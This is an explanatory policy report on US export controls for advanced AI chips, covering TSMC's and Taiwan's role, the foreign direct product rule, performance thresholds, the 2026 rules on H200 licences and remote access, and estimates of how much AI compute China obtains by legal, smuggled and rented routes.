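# Export controls on advanced chips and the possibility of sanctioning a chip-producing state

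## Who makes AI chips, and what does it mean to sanction a chip-producing state?

Export controls on advanced chips are government rules that ban, or require a license for, the transfer of powerful processors and the machines and software for making them to particular countries and buyers. The United States has applied such rules broadly to AI chips bound for China since October 2022, to limit the compute (the processing capacity for training and running AI models) that Chinese developers can obtain. The rules are effective because very few companies can make these chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that Beijing regards as part of China.

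Because of that concentration, a government could also conceivably take the harsher step of sanctioning a chip-producing state, meaning one whose territory holds a large share of some stage of chip manufacture. Taiwan holds such a share for advanced processors, and South Korea does for memory. No government has embargoed Taiwan's chips. People who discuss the idea may mean anything from a trade threat against the elected government in Taipei to cutting off factories that Chinese forces have seized. The physical route of a chip largely explains why those acts are so different.

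### From a design in California to a server rack

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022 at about $34,000. Faster processors have followed, but the same companies produce them through much the same steps.

Nvidia designs the chip in the United States and owns no chip factory. Its engineers decide what the processor should do, build an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The leading software suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and Arm, the best-known licensor of ready-made circuit blocks, is British. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip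 industry's trade association, puts US-headquartered firms' share of revenue from design software and licensed blocks at 68%.

Engineers draw a chip's layout for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. Smaller numbers indicate denser and more efficient chips. The engineers work from a kit of rules supplied by the chosen manufacturer, so Nvidia would have to rework a layout drawn for TSMC before Samsung could use it.

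TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It builds up the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. For each pattern, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects ultraviolet light onto it through a mask. The developed pattern then protects some of the material underneath, while the rest can be etched away. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. The H100 is made on a process in TSMC's 5-nanometre family. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make chips at 5 nanometres or below. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

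TSMC depends on outside suppliers for much of its other equipment too. Varadarajan and colleagues found that three companies, two American and one Japanese, held 70% to 80% of the market for machines that deposit layers of material and for machines that strip and clean them. Japan is home to at least three of the leading vendors in several classes of chemicals and other materials.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips wired together through the silicon, to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip. They ship the stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, sets the H100's processor alongside six memory stacks on a slice of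 silicon that carries signals between them. TSMC has been short of packaging capacity, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, describes the overflow going to ASE, another Taiwanese company.

Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged processors on boards and build the boards into servers. The largest, Foxconn, is also Taiwanese, though it has plants in several countries.

No single country controls the whole AI chip supply chain. American firms dominate design and Taiwan dominates manufacturing, but Dutch, Japanese, Korean and American suppliers could each halt manufacturing by withholding what they sell.

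### Why Taiwan's share can be 62%, 70% or 90%

A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), gives two of the most common figures: Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), and TSMC takes 70% of global foundry revenue. Other figures are much higher. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips that AI requires at about 90%, and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives "over 90%". These figures can all be roughly right because they count different things.

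The 62% is a share of factory capacity, based on 2024 data. The OECD defines capacity as the number of wafers a factory could start in a month, which doesn't account for the type or size of the chips, or how many of them work. A Samsung production line with poor yields and few orders counts as much as a TSMC line with the same wafer capacity that is fully booked with Nvidia chips. Capacity also includes production of phone and laptop processors, which use most of it. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025.

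The figure near 90% is a share of high-end chip output. It exceeds the capacity share because customers with the most demanding designs have overwhelmingly gone to TSMC. TSMC has rivals at the newest nodes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But Counterpoint Research still considers better yields the key to Samsung winning orders at advanced nodes.

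The 90% figure is uncertain. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, published in 2021, put 92% of all capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. In the 2024 successor study by Varadarajan and colleagues, which used the same cutoff, the shares for 2022 were 69% and 31%. Writers who give "over 90%" for advanced chips in general may be repeating the older capacity figure, which no longer holds. Some also use the 90% interchangeably for Taiwan and TSMC. DW attributes it to Taiwan in one sentence and to TSMC in another, although TSMC has been building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

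The 70% figure is one company's share of revenue. TSMC's share of foundry revenue had risen to 72.5% by the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce research reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Measuring by revenue gives extra weight to expensive chips and leaves out those that a firm such as Intel makes for its own products, since no customer pays a foundry for them. The share also depends heavily on how the market is defined. Zeng puts TSMC at 44% for 2026 in a broader market that also includes packaging and testing firms. Adding Taiwan's other foundries raises the figure. Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), written as Taiwan's representative in Singapore, gives the island more than 78% of the foundry market.

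The cutoff for "advanced" can change a country's share of chip capacity by half, even within one source's data. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites older TrendForce data in which Taiwan had about 46% of all foundry capacity, 68% of capacity at 16/14 nanometres or finer, and 80% of capacity that uses EUV machines. The OECD draws its line for advanced logic at 20 nanometres. By that definition, Taiwan's factories could start 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025 and those in the United States 0.84 million, measured in eight-inch wafers. Below 10 nanometres, Varadarajan and colleagues credited the United States with no capacity in 2022.

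The underlying records are also unreliable. The OECD found that one of the main commercial databases lists only one node for each factory, often the smallest it can produce, which tends to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes. The OECD also thinks China's actual capacity is probably higher than its own estimates, since Chinese firms have little incentive to disclose it.

The rough share of about 90% is the most relevant figure for the supply of AI compute because it covers the kind of chips AI uses. The capacity figures are better suited to questions about phones, cars and the wider economy. TSMC's revenue share is good evidence of its commercial power, but it does not measure how much production would be lost if Taiwan's factories stopped.

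### Export controls, sanctions and embargoes

An export control bars exporters from sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses, or requires them to apply for a licence first. Trade in everything else continues. The usual purpose is to prevent someone from acquiring a capability.

A sanction is a penalty on a state, company or person, meant to change the target's conduct or limit its capacity. It can take the form of frozen assets, visa bans or a refusal to buy the target's products. An embargo is a sanction that stops trade, either altogether or in one class of goods. It can block exports to the target, imports from it, or both, and the difference matters when the target is a state that is important for what it sells. A government that withholds machines from a chip factory leaves the factory's existing output on the market for a time, while a government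 that refuses to buy the chips goes without them immediately.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It treats export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them as one means of enforcement, and sanctions and visa bans as another. The distinction is less clear in practice. The US Entity List, which names organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, is legally an export control, but a listed company has good reason to call it a sanction. Economic models can also combine the two. Bloomberg Economics, for instance, used tariffs as a stand-in for financial sanctions, export bans and investment restrictions.

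The word "state" also needs care, because the United States cut official ties with Taipei in 1979. Calling Taiwan a chip-producing state describes who governs the territory where the factories are and does not imply a position on its legal status.

### Four measures that people confuse

Talk of "chip sanctions" and Taiwan can refer to any of the following.

| Measure | Who imposes it | Who is meant to be hurt | What stops moving |
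|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what a friendly state's foundry makes for a third country | The United States | Chinese chip designers and AI developers | Advanced chips from Taiwan to Chinese customers |
| Penalising the friendly state itself | The United States or a coalition | Taiwan's government and its chip industry | Chips out of Taiwan, or machines, software and money into it |
| Cutting off Taiwan's factories after a takeover by Beijing | The United States and the allies that supply the factories | The government in Beijing | Machines, spare parts, software and materials into Taiwan, and perhaps chips out of it |
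| Restricting a rival that makes its own chips | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands | China's chipmakers | Chipmaking machines and components such as HBM into China |

Restricting which customers a foundry in a friendly state can supply is established practice. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped shipping wafers to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, to comply with American rules, which applied to TSMC because its factories use US technology. The rules were aimed at Huawei, and TSMC's loss of a large customer was a side effect.

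A penalty on Taiwan itself would be meant to cause that harm. The closest example so far is American pressure on Taiwan to move production to the United States. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, and its forceful approach has made Taiwanese people trust it less. This pressure is a kind of coercion, but Taiwan continues to supply chips, and the administration wants more of them made in Arizona. A real sanction would need a different motive. One possibility is getting a reluctant state to join the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which allows economic sanctions if milder inducements fail. They do not single out Taiwan, but a chip-producing state that refused to join would be an obvious candidate.

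If Beijing took control of Taiwan, the factories might be the same, but a cut-off would then target the Chinese government, though Taiwanese engineers and companies would still suffer from it. The decision would also no longer lie with Washington alone, because ASML's machines come from the Netherlands and many of the materials from Japan. A Chinese blockade would be different from either kind of sanction. In the blockade that Bloomberg Economics describes, Beijing stops ships and aircraft to force Taiwan to submit, so Chinese coercion keeps chips from leaving the island whether or not any other government has imposed a sanction.

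Washington cannot restrict China's own chipmakers by instructing a foundry in Taiwan, so it can only try, with its allies, to keep the machines and components they need out of China. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, took 5.4% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). After losing access to TSMC, Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend processors, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count.

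The United States controls China's access to chipmaking machinery and also limits TSMC's Chinese customers. These policies support each other because a Chinese firm that cannot order chips from Taiwan has more reason to make them at home, and the machinery controls make that harder. Sanctions on Taipei would help neither policy, since the limits on TSMC's customers depend partly on Taiwan's cooperation. If Beijing took over Taiwan, the two policies would no longer be distinct, because China would control the foundry whose sales to Chinese customers Washington now restricts.

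## How can Washington decide what a factory in Taiwan makes?

The United States cannot legally order TSMC to build anything, but its rules treat many of the chips TSMC makes much like American exports. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to send them to certain customers, and Washington can refuse. That veto ended TSMC's business with Huawei in 2020. In November 2026 it led TSMC to halt some of the advanced work it was still doing for Chinese chip designers.

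### The foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its regulations cover anything located in the United States, and American-made goods wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai, because American technology went into making it.

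In outline, a foundry first checks whether the chip is the "direct product" of certain listed kinds of American technology or software, or comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology. If so, the foundry checks what the chip is and where it is going, because BIS has written several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced computing covers processors above a performance threshold, while others cover almost any chip if the buyer is a particular company. If the chip and the buyer both fall within one of these versions, the foundry needs a licence or an applicable exemption. BIS judges licence applications under a published policy, which for AI chips going to China has usually been a "presumption of denial", meaning that the applicant should expect a refusal.

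The equipment clause makes the rule hard to avoid. One essential machine on the production line is enough to trigger it, even if that machine only tests the chips. American companies supply so much equipment and design software that a foundry trying to escape the rule would have to replace much of its factory, and its customers would have to find new design tools. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it is "extremely challenging" to make a chip above the control thresholds without US technology, software and tools.

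American officials can't physically stop TSMC from shipping without a licence, but BIS could then fine the company or, at the extreme, put it on the Entity List and cut it off from American machines, spare parts and servicing. Listing TSMC is not very credible as a first response, because it would also deprive Nvidia and Apple of their chips. TSMC still has reason to comply, because it earns most of its revenue from North American customers, and no Chinese order is worth a serious dispute with the government that regulates both those customers and its suppliers.

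BIS has kept extending the rule. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of it for chipmaking equipment made abroad, and the same package put controls on high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 BIS wrote into the rule its authority to notify a company directly that a particular foreign-made item is covered and needs a licence.

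### What Huawei and Russia's chip designers lost

The rule is decades old, but BIS first used it against a major foundry customer in May 2020. Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year, but TSMC had kept making its processors, which was legal because American content made up too little of each chip's value for the regulations to apply. The 2020 amendment covered chips designed by Huawei or its design subsidiary, HiSilicon, if a factory made them with American equipment, regardless of how much American content they contained. Foundries had until mid-September to deliver wafers already in production. Huawei could still have bought processors designed by someone else, so in August BIS extended the rule to nearly any chip made with American tools if Huawei was a party to the sale.

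TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May and shipped its last wafers in September. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple. Huawei lost its only source of 5-nanometre processors, and the head of its phone business, Richard Yu, said that year's high-end Kirin phone chip might be the last. The company sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, that November. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion, and revenue from its consumer business fell by about half.

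The foundry ban caused only part of that fall. Huawei had already lost access to Google's phone software in 2019, and selling Honor removed a large business from its books. The loss was also temporary. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The ban had set Huawei back about three years in high-end phones and given it a strong reason to help build up a Chinese supplier.

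Russian chip designers had no domestic foundry comparable to China's SMIC. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS wrote one version of the foreign direct product rule for Russia as a whole and a stricter one for its military. Two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed processors to replace Intel's in government computers. TSMC made their chips at 28 nanometres, and both companies had newer designs for its 16-nanometre process. TSMC announced that it would comply with the new controls, and Taiwan's government adopted its own restrictions.

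The two firms kept their designs and engineers but lost the only practical way to make their best chips. MCST said it would move work to Mikron, a Russian factory whose finest established process was 90 nanometres, several generations behind. A processor designed for 16 nanometres would be far larger, slower and hotter at 90, if it could be made at all. Huawei faced much the same American rule as the Russian firms, but their fortunes differed mainly because China had a foundry capable of improving.

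### Which chips count as AI chips

The measures against Huawei depended on who the buyer was. In October 2022, BIS added controls based on the type of chip, which applied to China as a whole.

The 2022 controls covered a chip if it met both of two thresholds. It had to move data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was operating on, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, met the first threshold exactly and slightly exceeded the second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second, so it was legal to sell in China. Nvidia took the same approach with the H800, a version of the H100.

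BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had banned. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November of that year, removed the connection-speed test and relied on processing power. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. The chip's maker must use the rate for ordinary "dense" calculations. The much higher rates in advertisements often assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in the data.

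An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that gives 989 trillion operations, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation then counts for half as much, so the result is almost the same.

The main control applies to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The control also applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of 19.4. A lower tier of controls covers some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2.

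The makers' published specifications give these approximate values:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

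Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the new limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. But it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, which helps when running a trained model. The thresholds did not cover bandwidth, so the US government had to tell Nvidia separately, in April 2025, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

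The 2023 rule also covered purchases made outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by a trade law firm, describes a worldwide licence requirement for sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of 22 such countries. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, just as sales to its parent did.

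### The presumption against advanced chips

Unlike Nvidia, which knows the TPP of every chip it sells, a foundry may not know the TPP of a chip it makes for someone else. This gave dishonest customers a way around the controls. In its January 2025 rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, BIS explained that contracts can bar a foundry from examining a customer's design files, and that the files may not show a chip's performance anyway. A customer could also order pieces of silicon that each seemed too weak to be controlled, then have another company package several together into a controlled processor.

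Until then BIS had mainly relied on warning signs. In 2023 it told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. Chinese buyers were also using intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls.

The due diligence rule shifted the burden of proof to foundries. If a foundry makes a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those nodes, BIS presumes the chip is a controlled AI chip designed for data centres. Unless the foundry can rebut that presumption, it needs any licence such a chip would require. BIS chose the process node as the trigger because a foundry always knows which node it is using.

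The rule gave foundries three ways to rebut the presumption.

One way was to show that the designer was trustworthy. BIS published a list of 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also accepted "authorised" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in countries on two US lists made up largely of allies and partners, provided they gave the foundry information that it would pass to BIS every quarter. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China could not qualify for either status. From April 2026, a designer was to keep authorised status for only 180 days after applying for the approved list, but BIS (2026) postponed the start of this limit to 31 December.

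A foundry could also package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies could instead package the chip and make the same attestation. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre by the chip's area. At 100 million per square millimetre, for example, a chip of 300 square millimetres reaches the 30 billion limit. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. Apple's A17 Pro, a high-end phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion, so a Chinese designer of comparable phone chips could still use TSMC without a licence. Some designers of smaller AI chips could too.

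*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the due diligence rule and the AI Diffusion Rule as a pair. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for low-risk buyers, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The due diligence rule stayed in place, including the transistor-count attestations that Chinese customers depended on.

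### Licences for the H200

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on finished chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 qualifies comfortably. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and Nvidia's newer B200 is well above both limits.

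The conditions cover more than the chip's performance. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply to avoid the sale delaying any American order, and that the sale won't divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s to American users, it could export at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

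The capacity condition gives Washington some influence over how TSMC divides its production, even though TSMC is not the applicant. Nvidia must be able to show that wafers for its Chinese customers would not otherwise have become chips for American customers. That is hard to show when a foundry has no spare capacity, and whether such sales displace US buyers is in dispute.

The gentler policy applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China directly from Taiwan, or from any other country, still face a presumption of denial. A seller must therefore bring the H200s to the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before the chips go to China. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

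BIS did not promise to approve any application, and the new policy did not help Chinese designers who wanted TSMC to make the processors they had designed.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

In late 2026 the rules still left Chinese companies at least two ways to get access to advanced computing. They could rent it from data centres abroad, or have TSMC or Samsung make chips below the transistor limit. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts both. BIS released it in mid-November and it took effect on the 19th, with comments due by January 2027. Unusually, the press release from BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

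Renting chips remotely had been legal because BIS held that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything the regulations covered. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this view to an opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could thus buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company that could not have bought them itself.

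The new rule controls chips by their intended use and does not restrict the rental itself. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries, or to those companies' subsidiaries. That limit equals about 758 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each, or about 333 of the faster B200s.

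That is a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies, but its 758 H100s could supply the computing time for the main training of DeepSeek's V3 model in around five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that this training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time in 2024, and the H800 has about the same processing power as an H100.

BIS has tried to stop operators from dividing a large cluster into smaller ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the limit applies across "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work between them. It is less clear how the rule would stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The firm suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the aggregation method.

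The control also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that bought its processors for European customers needs a licence if it later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit. Centres that were already over the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

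The legal basis is open to challenge in places. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable", and Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the 2009 position without completely overturning it. Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology and so let it regulate the rental directly. A law would also be harder than a rule for a later administration to undo. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

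Exporters now also need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, although the remote-access limit applies to both.

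BIS also warned governments that it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. An import restriction imposed for that reason would be closer to a sanction on a state than to an export control. Taiwan is not among the five countries, but the warning is not limited to them.

The change that matters most to foundries leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, that attestations about transistor counts from the foundry or an approved packager are no longer accepted if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five newly restricted countries. Only the route through approved or authorised designers remains.

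A designer in Singapore with no Chinese owner can seek BIS's approval. A Chinese designer is not eligible, so it needs a licence for every chip at 16 nanometres or below that it wants from TSMC or Samsung, however few transistors the chip has. One account describes the rule's target as Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia that split their designs into pieces below the transistor limit and ordered them from Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

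The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which Morrison Foerster considers important. Without that scope, an AI chip going from Taiwan to a data centre in a third country might have fallen outside American jurisdiction.

### How TSMC and Samsung responded

The foundries acted almost at once. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC's guidance generally limits Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and even there they may not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

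Those last conditions appear to go further than the presumption, which does not cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips. They make sense as a precaution, because a customer could otherwise try to combine many older chips into a powerful processor. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States or Europe. In public, the company said only that it would comply with the new regulations where they applied and that it did not comment on rumours.

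Samsung suspended some shipments too. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would hold back certain chips until licences arrived. It names Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Samsung customers. Not all of their orders have stopped, and the size of the suspension is unknown.

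It is also unclear how much AI computing power China was getting this way. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify how their chips were being made. Limited to 30 billion transistors, each chip would have been much less powerful than an H100.

The rule affects many products unrelated to AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are a decade old and that phone, television and car chips are at risk. A foundry could previously clear such a chip by attesting to its transistor count, but now an official in Washington has to decide. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the US government to approve consumer phone chips but warned that waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production.

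Chinese designers who cannot get a licence will have to use older processes or move to a Chinese foundry. For chips near 7 nanometres, the main Chinese option is SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for capacity.

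## How much AI compute does China get, and by which routes?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They had the equivalent of a little over 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a world total of about 20 million, while Google alone had around 5 million.

The 5% leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. With both included, Chinese developers may have had access to about 14% of the world's compute. The 14% is much less certain, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

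### Counting a country's chips

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the major designers have sold, mainly from the designers' revenue, and then works out who bought them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* initially put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and later data raised it to about 20 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chip counts to H100 equivalents. It divides the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. To assign chips to owners, Epoch uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from a plausible range, and publishes the median result.

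China's legal chip purchases are easier to estimate than most, because Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to fit the export rules and sold nearly all of them to Chinese customers. Epoch's total for China includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure only arithmetic performance, so they can understate a chip with other strengths. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, although its faster memory arguably makes it better for running a trained model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e to the total.

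The most complete public count by route is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria compiled in spring 2026. It uses the same unit and takes many of its figures from Epoch.

| Route | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
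| Chips by Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei's processors account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Huawei's processors and the legal purchases total 1.16 million H100e, close to Epoch's figure for what China owns. The difference between 5% and 14% therefore comes almost entirely from smuggling, renting and the smaller Chinese chip companies.

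### Legal purchases

Nearly half of the compute that China bought legally came from Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia sold them until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence. The US agreed to allow sales again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

Washington's December 2025 decision to license the H200 could have made legal purchases by far the largest route. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change in policy would shrink the performance gap between controlled and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar calculation for the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It found that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips and nobody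 smuggled any, and that approving the B30A for China would reduce that advantage to less than four times.

Very few licensed chips have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so these chips add about 40,000 H100e, less than a tenth of China's earlier legal purchases. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that Nvidia had halted shipments of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, by the end of November.

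### Smuggling

Smugglers typically set up or find a company outside China that can buy restricted servers openly, then send the hardware to China through brokers. Selling the chips is legal once they are in China, so the resale market is fairly visible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses evidence from both ends of this trade to estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

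Epoch estimated smuggled compute from the export side by listing cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It then discounted the list for false allegations and failed deliveries and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. Epoch also made an estimate from the Chinese side. It multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave a median of 700,000 H100e.

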